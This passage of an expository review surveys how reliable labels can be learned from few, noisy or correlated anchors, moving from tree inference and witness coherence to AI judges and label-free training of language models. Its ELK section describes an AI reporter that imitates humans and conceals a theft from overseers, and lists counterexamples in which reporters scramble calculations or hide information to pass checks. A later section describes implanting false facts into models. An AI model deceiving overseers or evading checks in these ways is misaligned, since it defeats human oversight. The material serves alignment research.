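This grows with distance if m(1 − 2e)² > 1 and otherwise shrinks or stays the same. The sketch ignores that votes share links. A wrong link next to the top misdirects every vote that passes through it, so accuracy never reaches 100%. Mossel's *Survey: Information Flow on Trees* accounts for the shared links and gives the same condition. If m(1 − 2e)² > 1, accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin however distant the anchors are. Otherwise it falls to 50%, even for the best possible method.

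With e = 0.1, the quantity is 1.28 for two branches, so influence survives, but only 0.64 for a chain. Influence survives link error rates of up to 14.6% with two branches and up to 21.1% with three.

This condition also gives the detection threshold for the stochastic block model. There, m is the average number of links per node, (a + b)/2, and e is the share of links that join nodes with different labels, b/(a + b). With these values the condition becomes (a − b)² > 2(a + b).

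Mossel notes that a simple majority of all the distant votes has the same threshold as the best method. Biologists who infer ancestors' traits often use a rule that does worse, in which they settle each point of a family tree from the points just below it and leave ties open. When each point has two branches, this rule stops working once links are wrong 12.5% of the time, because it passes on the result of each local vote but not how close the vote was. At e = 0.1 the rule still works, and its accuracy levels off at about 77%.

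Yu and Polyanskiy proved that as the anchors get more distant, the accuracy of the best method approaches the same value whether the anchors are perfect or barely better than guesses. However, the accuracy may get close to that value only at very large distances. With two branches and e = 0.1, there are about a million anchors 20 links down. If each is right 51% of the time, their majority vote is correct about the top label only about 59% of the time.

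### A noisy label on every node

In most networks, weak labels would be nearby as well as far away. Elchanan Mossel and Jiaming Xu studied this case in *Local Algorithms for Block Models with Side Information*, giving every node in the stochastic block model a label that is wrong with the same probability α, independently of the others. Their algorithm, belief propagation, starts with the odds from each node's own label and repeatedly updates them with messages from its neighbors. Each message is weaker than the sender's own odds, because linked nodes can have different true labels.

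For example, let a = 5, b = 1 and α = 0.3. A node's own label "true" gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, in favor of true. A neighbor labeled "false" gives odds of 1.73 to 1 against, after allowing for the one link in six that joins different labels. One such neighbor can't outweigh the node's own label, but two can, since 1.73² is 2.98. However certain a neighbor's true label is, the odds from its message are at most a/b, or 5 to 1.

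Mossel and Xu proved that no algorithm, even one with access to the whole network, gets more labels right on average than belief propagation when links are very weak evidence, when they are strong evidence, or when the noisy labels are accurate enough. Their proof compares belief propagation with a method that also receives the exact labels of all nodes at some large distance. In these cases the exact labels make no difference in the limit, because the noisy labels nearby already provide the same useful information.

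Mossel and Xu left open whether this holds when only a small fraction of nodes have noisy labels. Yu and Polyanskiy's later theorem, which covers all values of a, b and α, also answers this question, as long as the fraction is fixed and the labeled nodes are random. It applies to any independent source of labels that is symmetric between "true" and "false", including one that leaves most nodes unlabeled.

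For networks with many links per node, Mossel and Xu give a formula for the accuracy. When 70% of the labels are correct and the links are at the detection threshold, where links alone reveal nothing, using both gives about 77% accuracy. If (a − b)² is a quarter of the threshold value, accuracy is 70.2%, so the links add almost nothing.

These results assume that the two groups are equally large. Stegehuis and Massoulié found that belief propagation can settle on a less accurate answer than the best one when the groups are unequal (*Efficient inference in stochastic block models with vertex labels*, 2018). More informative labels can prevent this. A trainer whose set contains few true statements may therefore gain more from improving the labels than the average figures suggest.

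Noisy labels help much less when a trainer needs every label to be right. Saad and Nosratinia (2018), in *Community Detection with Side Information*, consider networks where the number of links per node grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, n, so that all the labels can be recovered if the links are informative enough. Noisy labels of a fixed accuracy don't change how informative the links must be, because in a large network some nodes have both misleading links and wrong labels. The labels make a difference only if their error rate shrinks as a power of n. If the labels are correct but some are missing, the missing share has to shrink in the same way, for instance to one in 1,000 for a million nodes.

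### How reliable an anchor must be

Anchors that are right 51% of the time are useful in large enough numbers. Philosophers have debated whether agreement could make witnesses useful even if they have no reliability of their own. In 1946, C. I. Lewis observed that a story can become highly probable if several unreliable witnesses tell it independently, but he thought each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour argued in 1985 that they needed none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes how later philosophers turned this disagreement into a question that probability theory can answer.

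The answer follows from *likelihood ratios*. For a witness who reports that a statement is true, let L be the probability of that report if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Bayes' theorem says that the report multiplies the odds of the statement by L. If the witnesses are independent once we fix whether the statement is true, we can multiply their ratios, so n matching reports give

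new odds = old odds × Lⁿ.

If a single report leaves the probability unchanged, L is 1. Then Lⁿ is also 1, so even a thousand matching reports leave the probability unchanged. Michael Huemer published this argument in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) extended it to reports that differ but fit together, such as one witness saying that a robbery suspect has a gun and another saying that he is a professional criminal.

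If L is even slightly above 1, repeated agreement has a large effect. A witness who is right 70% of the time, whether the statement is true or false, has L = 7/3. If a statement starts with a 1% probability of being true, one such witness affirming it raises that to 2.3%, five raise it to 41%, and ten to 98%. When these witnesses disagree, only the margin matters, so a vote of seven to two raises the probability as much as five to none.

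Lewis also pointed out that false witnesses are unlikely to agree by chance because they have many stories to choose from. Suppose one of a city's 1,000 bridges has a cracked beam. Each witness has a 1% chance of knowing which one, and otherwise names a bridge at random. If one witness names a bridge, the chance that it is cracked is 1.1%. That chance rises to 11% if two witnesses name the same bridge, 58% if three do, and 94% if four do. On a true-or-false question, the same witnesses would be right 50.5% of the time, and agreement among four would raise the probability of an answer from 50% to only 52%. A trainer with unreliable labelers can therefore learn more by asking what year a bridge opened than by asking whether it opened before 1900.

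Huemer later decided that his argument did not refute BonJour. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article, he rejects the assumption that the reports are independent once we fix whether the statement is true. Suppose two witnesses both assert a true statement 40% of the time, neither does 40% of the time, and just one does 20% of the time. For a false statement, the figures are 10%, 10% and 80%. Each witness asserts true and false statements equally often, so a single report is no evidence that the statement is true. But they are four times as likely to both assert a true statement as a false one.

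In this example, the witnesses are also four times as likely to both stay silent if the statement is true, so their shared silence is evidence for it. Huemer shows that this strange result follows in general, and avoids it by changing the definition of a witness with no credibility. Under his new definition, one witness's assertion must leave the statement's probability unchanged when the other witness does not make the same assertion.

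With this change, the argument no longer establishes what BonJour wanted to show. If an assertion raises the statement's probability when the other witness matches it and has no effect otherwise, then it raises the probability on average. Someone who has heard only the first witness should already find the statement more likely, so that witness has some credibility by the original standard. The encyclopedia mentions another defense by William Roche, who reads BonJour as requiring only that each report leave the statement at a probability of 50%. For a statement that started at 1%, such a report has a likelihood ratio of 99, which is very strong evidence.

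Anchors therefore need only be more accurate than chance, provided that the trainer can collect enough of them and that their errors are independent. Olsson notes that a little influence between witnesses only weakens the effect of their agreement. But if one witness repeats what another said, the second report adds no evidence.

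## Anchors that share a bias

Anchors can share the same errors even if the people who supply them never talk. If a guidebook misprints the bridge's opening date as 1905, everyone who relies on it will mark s1 and s3 false and s2 and s4 true, so a majority vote among a thousand of them is no more accurate than the book.

Errors with a common cause are a *shared bias*. The cause may also be the false beliefs of a single supervisor, who can be a person or a model. The argument that such a supervisor will mislead training has three premises:

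1. The supervisor's beliefs about the statements form a coherent labeling, H, which differs from the true labeling, T.
2. The anchors are labels from H.
3. Training selects the coherent labeling that matches the most anchors.

Training therefore selects H once the anchors include a defining set for it. H matches every anchor, while T fails to match any anchor on a separating example. Suppose T and H disagree on 5% of statements and the anchors are chosen at random. The chance that T still matches every anchor is 60% after 10 anchors and 0.6% after 100. Adding anchors would make training more likely to select T if the anchors' errors were independent, but here it rules T out because the anchors share a bias.

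### Supervisors who contradict themselves

People's beliefs don't always fit together, so the first premise can fail. Suppose a reader of the guidebook also knows that a photograph from 1895 shows the finished bridge. If the trainer adds a statement about the photograph and the rule that it implies s1, the reader's answers break a constraint, and the trainer knows that at least one answer is wrong.

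This helps only if the trainer investigates. With anchors on s1 to s4 and on the photograph, four labels support the late date and one supports the early date. The coherent labeling that matches the most anchors keeps all four wrong labels and changes the correct one, marking the claim that the photograph exists as false. A majority vote makes sense when errors are independent, but these four all come from one misprint.

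More constraints give a false belief more chances to conflict with the supervisor's other beliefs, but they cannot expose a supervisor who is consistently wrong.

### Anchors only where the supervisor is right

A careful trainer might choose anchors only from questions that the supervisor almost certainly gets right. The anchors are then correct, but T and H both match all of them, so the choice between them depends on salience. This happened in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which Alice was wrong only about companies and the labels covered only other topics.

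Breaking the tie requires a separating example with a correct label. The supervisor is wrong about every separating example, so the label has to come from another source, such as a measurement, a later outcome, or an expert who doesn't share the false belief.

If all anchors count equally, the trainer may need many such labels. Of 1,000 random anchors from a supervisor who is wrong 5% of the time, about 950 match both T and H, and about 50 match only H. T matches more anchors than H if the trainer adds 51 correct labels on separating examples. A trainer who doesn't know which statements are separating examples would need about 1,000 correct labels on random statements to get that many. But if the trainer knows that the new source never errs, its labels can override the others, and one on a separating example is enough to exclude H.

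### A reporter that imitates people

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, analyzes a case in which nobody can label the separating examples. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a false image.

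The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the false image correctly. The trainers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on human answers about scenes simple enough for people to understand.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into answers. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. They give the same answers for every scene that people understand. If someone steals the diamond and the video hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. The human simulator's answers are H, and the direct translator's are T as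 long as the predictor is right.

If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator can copy those mistakes and score better in training than the direct translator. If they make none, the two reporters score equally. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, but they know of no argument that it must. They want a method that works however capable models become, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a possible model for which it would plausibly fail, without requiring experimental evidence.

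### Better labels

Some proposed remedies try to obtain correct labels on separating examples. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could find. An operator who exploits one of them knows about the tampering, while an observer who happens to check three others does not. The operator's label would count against a reporter that imitates the observer.

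But it would not count against a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would match all the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more and so label harder scenes. Christiano and colleagues object that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. The predictor could then contain information about attacks that people and their assistants would not discover with reasonable effort. A more speculative proposal is to search for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. The resulting picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label statements about diamonds.

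Better labels therefore exclude some rivals, but a rival that imitates a better-informed person can remain.

### Penalties against imitation

Other remedies change the third premise by adding a penalty to the training score. The penalty is meant to be larger for the human simulator, so that the direct translator scores better when both match the labels.

A penalty on complexity would favor the human simulator over the direct translator if the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed, while the rules for translating the predictor's internal state get longer as the predictor gets larger and its concepts less familiar. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, although Christiano and colleagues think that training on hard enough problems might give the direct translator a lasting advantage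 in speed.

The predictor produces the video at the end of its calculation, so one could also penalize reporters for using the late stages of that calculation. But the calculation may determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a thief first makes the camera show the diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if this works. Once the camera is compromised, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe without computing whether the theft takes place.

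Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with too many different predictors. A human simulator would work with many because it needs only the actions and the video, while a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for any predictor but one.

The remaining proposal is to check whether answers about different scenes fit together. Suppose that after a certain action, the predictor gives a 49% chance that someone tampers with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People who don't understand the action would put both chances at 1%. When the video shows a safe diamond, which happens about half the time, the human simulator infers that one of the two events probably happened and assigns them equal probability. It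 therefore reports each event about 25% of the time but both together less than 1% of the time. If the events were unrelated, it would report both 6% of the time. People could notice this odd pattern and penalize it.

A human simulator could adjust its answers to remove the patterns that people look for. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of passing such checks always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The many coherent labelings in the bridge example support this, but they don't show that passing the checks would be easy. Christiano and colleagues think some check might make it easier to answer honestly.

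Even a penalty that works can fail if the labels share a bias. Suppose the penalty gives the direct translator an advantage worth 10 mismatched anchors, and people mislabel 1% of scenes in a way that the human simulator can copy. About 1,000 anchors would include 10 of these errors, enough to cancel the advantage. To keep it, trainers must make errors rarer as they add labels, or use methods that need fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a model to point out how a human answer might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers on hard questions. They consider label errors an easier problem than the tie between the translator and the simulator.

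The organization then invited others to propose solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published, but it found new counterexamples to the main types of prizewinning proposal. The table lists some of the types the report discusses, including two that earned only honorable mentions.

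| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that a person would consider possible |
| Penalize reporters that would help another model predict human beliefs | The human simulator scrambles its calculations so that other models can't reuse them |
| Reward answers that help another model perform a task | The reporter hides useful information in details that people can't check |
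| Require similar answers for similar internal states | The predictor stores facts as sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter uses | What people will believe depends on less of the state than the truth does |

These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a guaranteed method exists at perhaps 50%.

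### The effective number of anchors

So far the anchors have shared all their errors, but in practice they often share only some of them. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two anchors on the same question. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the anchors are always wrong together. If every pair of n anchors has correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

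To derive this, we score each anchor 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of one score v. The variance of the sum of n scores is nv plus n(n − 1) covariances of rv each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent scores has variance v/k, which is the same when k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number above.

| Correlation | 10 anchors | 100 anchors | 1,000 anchors | Limit (1/r) |
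|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred anchors are worth about five, and no number of anchors is worth more.

The effective number describes how much the average varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. Suppose 101 anchors are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, which makes the effective number about five. A majority of five independent anchors would be right 84% of the time. If the 101 anchors all copy one source on a random 20% of questions and are independent on the rest, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The correlation is the same if each anchor instead has a separate 45% chance of copying the source on every question, but then the majority is nearly always wrong when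 the source is wrong, so it is right only about 70% of the time.

Measuring the correlation of errors also takes some correct labels, because anchors may agree simply because they are right.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to label data and grade answers, and sometimes combine several models in the hope that their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. By the same calculation, any number of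 similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate a majority vote would be if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. The table also includes SNLI, which is similar to MNLI; AlphaNLI, where judges pick the better of two hypotheses; and RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if independent |
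|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors were independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

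Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of the "errors" on MNLI may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The result was no better on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favors people because the majority's answer counts as correct, so a bias that most people share cannot count as an error.

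A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields. Nine judges graded the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

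Their similarity measure is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. The adjustment for chance is necessary because accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Unlike the correlation that Kohli used, this measure accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

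The judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This is consistent with judges accepting mistakes they would make themselves, although the study didn't establish the cause.

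Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better judges make fewer errors, but a second judge is then less likely to catch those that remain. (They also found that a student gains less from a supervisor whose errors resemble its own.)

### How far a false belief spreads

A bias in the training data might change a model's answers only to questions the data cover, or to many others as well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this by training false facts into language models. In most of their experiments, they used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 facts one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that were consistent with a detailed description of a world in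 which the fact was true. The researchers then trained the model on a mix of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far its effects spread, the researchers asked the model for answers that depended on it indirectly, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases. For most facts, all three kinds of answers shifted toward the false version. A false law of gravity even changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

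The false facts were also hard to dislodge. Telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles made little difference for most facts. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. Larger models adopted the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

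Facts that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but flagged it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Similarly, a supervisor's false belief is easier to expose when it conflicts with many of the supervisor's other beliefs.

The variety of the documents mattered more than their apparent reliability. When all 40,000 documents paraphrased a single description, the model repeated the false fact just as readily when asked about it directly, but applied it much less to indirect questions. Replacing real people and institutions in the documents with fictional ones, or removing them, made no clear difference, so the model did not discount claims from less credible sources.

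The training also affected answers on more distant topics. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting every training document with a fixed marker made this less common. The researchers counted every mention of the topic, accurate or not, so these tests show that the topic became more salient, not that the model acquired false beliefs about other subjects.

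A few wrong labels would probably spread less than these facts did. Each fact came with about 20 million tokens of text, and the descriptions used to write the documents included some of its consequences, so the model didn't have to work out all of them.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect the false facts. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 unaltered topics. They trained a probe with correct labels on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The training data now included separating examples, because it contained implanted claims correctly labeled false. The probe detected most of the false facts on unseen topics, but missed the most plausible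 ones, which concerned recent events. It may have relied partly on the style of the documents, which used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. If so, it might not detect a false belief that a model learned from ordinary text.

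## Experiments with few labels in training language models

People training a language model usually can't list the alternative labelings, so they can use counting arguments only as a rough guide to how many labels to collect. Researchers have tried amounts ranging from no labels to correct answers for a fifth of the training problems.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which labels a dataset using only a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest score

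U = α × P − I.

To calculate P, the method hides one label at a time, takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labeled examples, and adds up the results. I is the number of pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct. The constant α is usually 50.

The confidence score R for the bridge gave every coherent labeling the same value. P can break such ties because it depends on what the model has learned about the words. For example, the model has already partly learned what "harmless" means, so P is higher when "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" are both marked true than when both are marked false.

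Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, and the rules are there to prevent this. Without them, almost every run on Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to pick the better of two responses, ended with all the labels the same. However, the penalty I for breaking rules is small. With α at 50, a drop in the probability of one label from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the score by about 6 points, while a broken rule lowers it by one or two. The search therefore also repairs broken rules directly.

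The search begins with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and changes any labels that now conflict. It keeps the result if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the result with a probability that is lower for larger falls and decreases as the search goes on. The search can return to examples it has already labeled, and it needs about two to four steps per example.

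The eight starting labels mainly give the model enough context to identify the task. They are not anchors, because nobody has checked them and the search can change them. With no starting labels, accuracy was close to chance. When every example started with a random label, the search often got stuck.

The table compares models that learned from these labels with models that learned from labels people supplied, and with contrast-consistent search. The models are Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest.

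| Task | Labels from the search | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's view) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | not reported |

### Where the information comes from

Wen and colleagues also started the search with eight wrong labels instead of random ones, and accuracy on TruthfulQA with the 8B model dropped only moderately. On the bridge's square, the starting point determined which corner training reached. Here, the score is higher for some labelings than for others, and the search can correct early mistakes. Most of the information therefore comes from pretraining.

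Another test compared the search's labels with equally accurate labels that had randomly placed errors. Models learned substantially more from the search's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task better.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same effect when models had to predict how people in a particular country or political party answer survey questions. On two survey datasets, equally accurate but less coherent examples lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. On one of these datasets, the less coherent examples were no more useful than no examples. If a model learns more from coherent labels than from scattered ones, it probably also learns more from coherent mistakes, which is a problem for a trainer whose supervisor has a consistent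 set of false beliefs.

The search can fail when pretraining doesn't point to the intended labels. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing, because the model hadn't learned in pretraining to associate mentions of the sun with better poems.

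Only outside information can help in a case like this, but a few labels might be enough. Suppose a model can represent 1,000 possible preferences, and each is equally likely to favor either poem in a random pair, independently of the others. After 10 labeled pairs, about one wrong preference would still fit the labels on average. After 17, the chance that any wrong preference still fits would be below 1%.

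Labels from people can also be worse than none. One task was to decide which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Labels found by the search led to about 80% accuracy, while people got about 60%. Five annotators also labeled 48 training pairs. Their labels never broke the consistency rule, but only 53.8% were right, and prompting the model with them did not bring out its ability to do the task.

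In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 machine-labeled comparisons and used it to score responses while training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model had learned from human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The human labels still contained information that the search missed, because on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

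Mahbub and colleagues combined the search with a small amount of human feedback. For groups about which the model had little information, they asked for labels on the questions where the search results were least certain. These labels improved predictions more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions.

### Simpler methods and a hidden answer key

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether the search was necessary, using the same datasets. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. A random label carries no information about which responses are better, so the example must have helped in some other way, such as by showing the format. The labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy leveled off at about 61% with randomly labeled examples and reached about 68% with correctly labeled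 ones.

Much of that gap closed when the researchers had the model label some examples, put those in the prompt, and repeated the process. Another low-compute method was to take the model's first answers, repair any that conflicted, and train on the result. This nearly matched training on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. For author gender, the model was already right about 75% of the time with no examples, so any method had little room to improve.

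They also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed, the accuracy of the search's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search at the peak. About 30 trusted labels could distinguish 75% accuracy from 46% roughly 95% of the time, so someone running a search that uses no labels may still need some to decide when to stop it.

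The TruthfulQA result has a different problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset allowed two answers to a question to have the same label only if their correct labels were the same, so the rule contained the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and several of the listed answers are false. If the model recognizes one of them as false, the rule requires it to label the others false too. The answers to each question therefore formed a single component, which one easy answer could anchor.

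Those experiments used fewer than 3,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, which are more than ten times larger, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods brought no gain, and accuracy with some fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers didn't test the original search at that size.

### Labels from an easy task

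Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on cases where truth competes with a more prominent feature, comparing prompting methods with several kinds of probe. On math problems, changing the punctuation of one of the two solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, compared with over 10 for a character's stated opinion. Presumably punctuation and tense are less salient to the model.

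Competing features also occur naturally. LIAR is a dataset of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy, except for probes that combined many principal components. In another dataset, of comments on news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual content even when the prompt was about sexual content. Specifying the intended feature in the prompt is therefore often not enough to select it.

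A trainer may have correct labels for an easy task but none for the hard task they care about. Canavan and colleagues used statements that one number is larger than another as the easy task. They trained a probe to minimize a weighted sum of its errors on those statements and its contrast-consistent search loss on the hard examples. They hoped that the hard examples would reveal which features were prominent in the hard task, and that the easy labels would rule out features unrelated to truth. In a variant, they combined many probes and gave more weight to those that ranked the easy statements correctly.

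Both approaches sometimes did better than the other methods, but neither did so reliably. Canavan and colleagues don't establish why. One likely reason is that a probe can mix features. Suppose its direction is the sum of a truth direction and a stronger one for political leaning. Political leaning hardly varies among statements about numbers, so the probe's answers there depend on truth, and it fits every easy label. On political statements, its answers depend mostly on political leaning. Excluding this probe would require a label on a political statement, such as a false statement from the side whose claims the probe tends to label true.

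Easy labels were more useful when all or nearly all the hard examples had the same true label. In a test on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, and the task was to recognize malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on easy labels, from number comparisons, ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. None of the other methods exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, a probe trained on the same easy labels ranked them correctly only 67% of the time.

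The methods were also confident about questions that have no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that mixed math solutions with political opinions. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Where people can't check the answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

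### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce rewarded outputs more often. On math problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. Majority-vote training uses no answer key. Instead, the model solves each problem several times, and the solutions that reach the most common answer earn the reward.

To see what this does to a single problem, suppose it has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates that with three solutions per step, the log-odds of the correct answer change on average in proportion to

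F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is 0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. A model that starts with 60% probability on the correct answer moves to 100%, and one that starts at 40% moves to 0% just as quickly.

Other rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs, such as a reward for low uncertainty, have much the same effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that these rewards all strengthen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and when it fell depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on training details.

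In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majorities cause the fall in performance. They trained three Qwen3 models with majority voting, and in a second set of runs used an answer key to leave out every problem the majority got wrong. Ordinary majority-vote training improved the models briefly and then made them much worse, while the filtered training remained stable. In the ordinary runs, wrong majorities made the model worse and the worse model produced more of them, so the majority answers became less accurate before performance collapsed.

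Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, tried to detect when the majority answer is wrong without using an answer key. Their method samples answers from a model, briefly trains a copy to avoid the model's most likely outputs, and samples again from the copy. It then picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two frequencies. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 60% to 10% after this training, while the correct one falls only from 30% to 25%. The harmonic means are 17% and 27%, so the method picks the correct answer. It would still pick a wrong answer that stayed frequent after the training. The gains were modest. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 50.9%, compared with 50.2% for majority voting and 53.5% for training with correct answers.

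### How a shared push can take over

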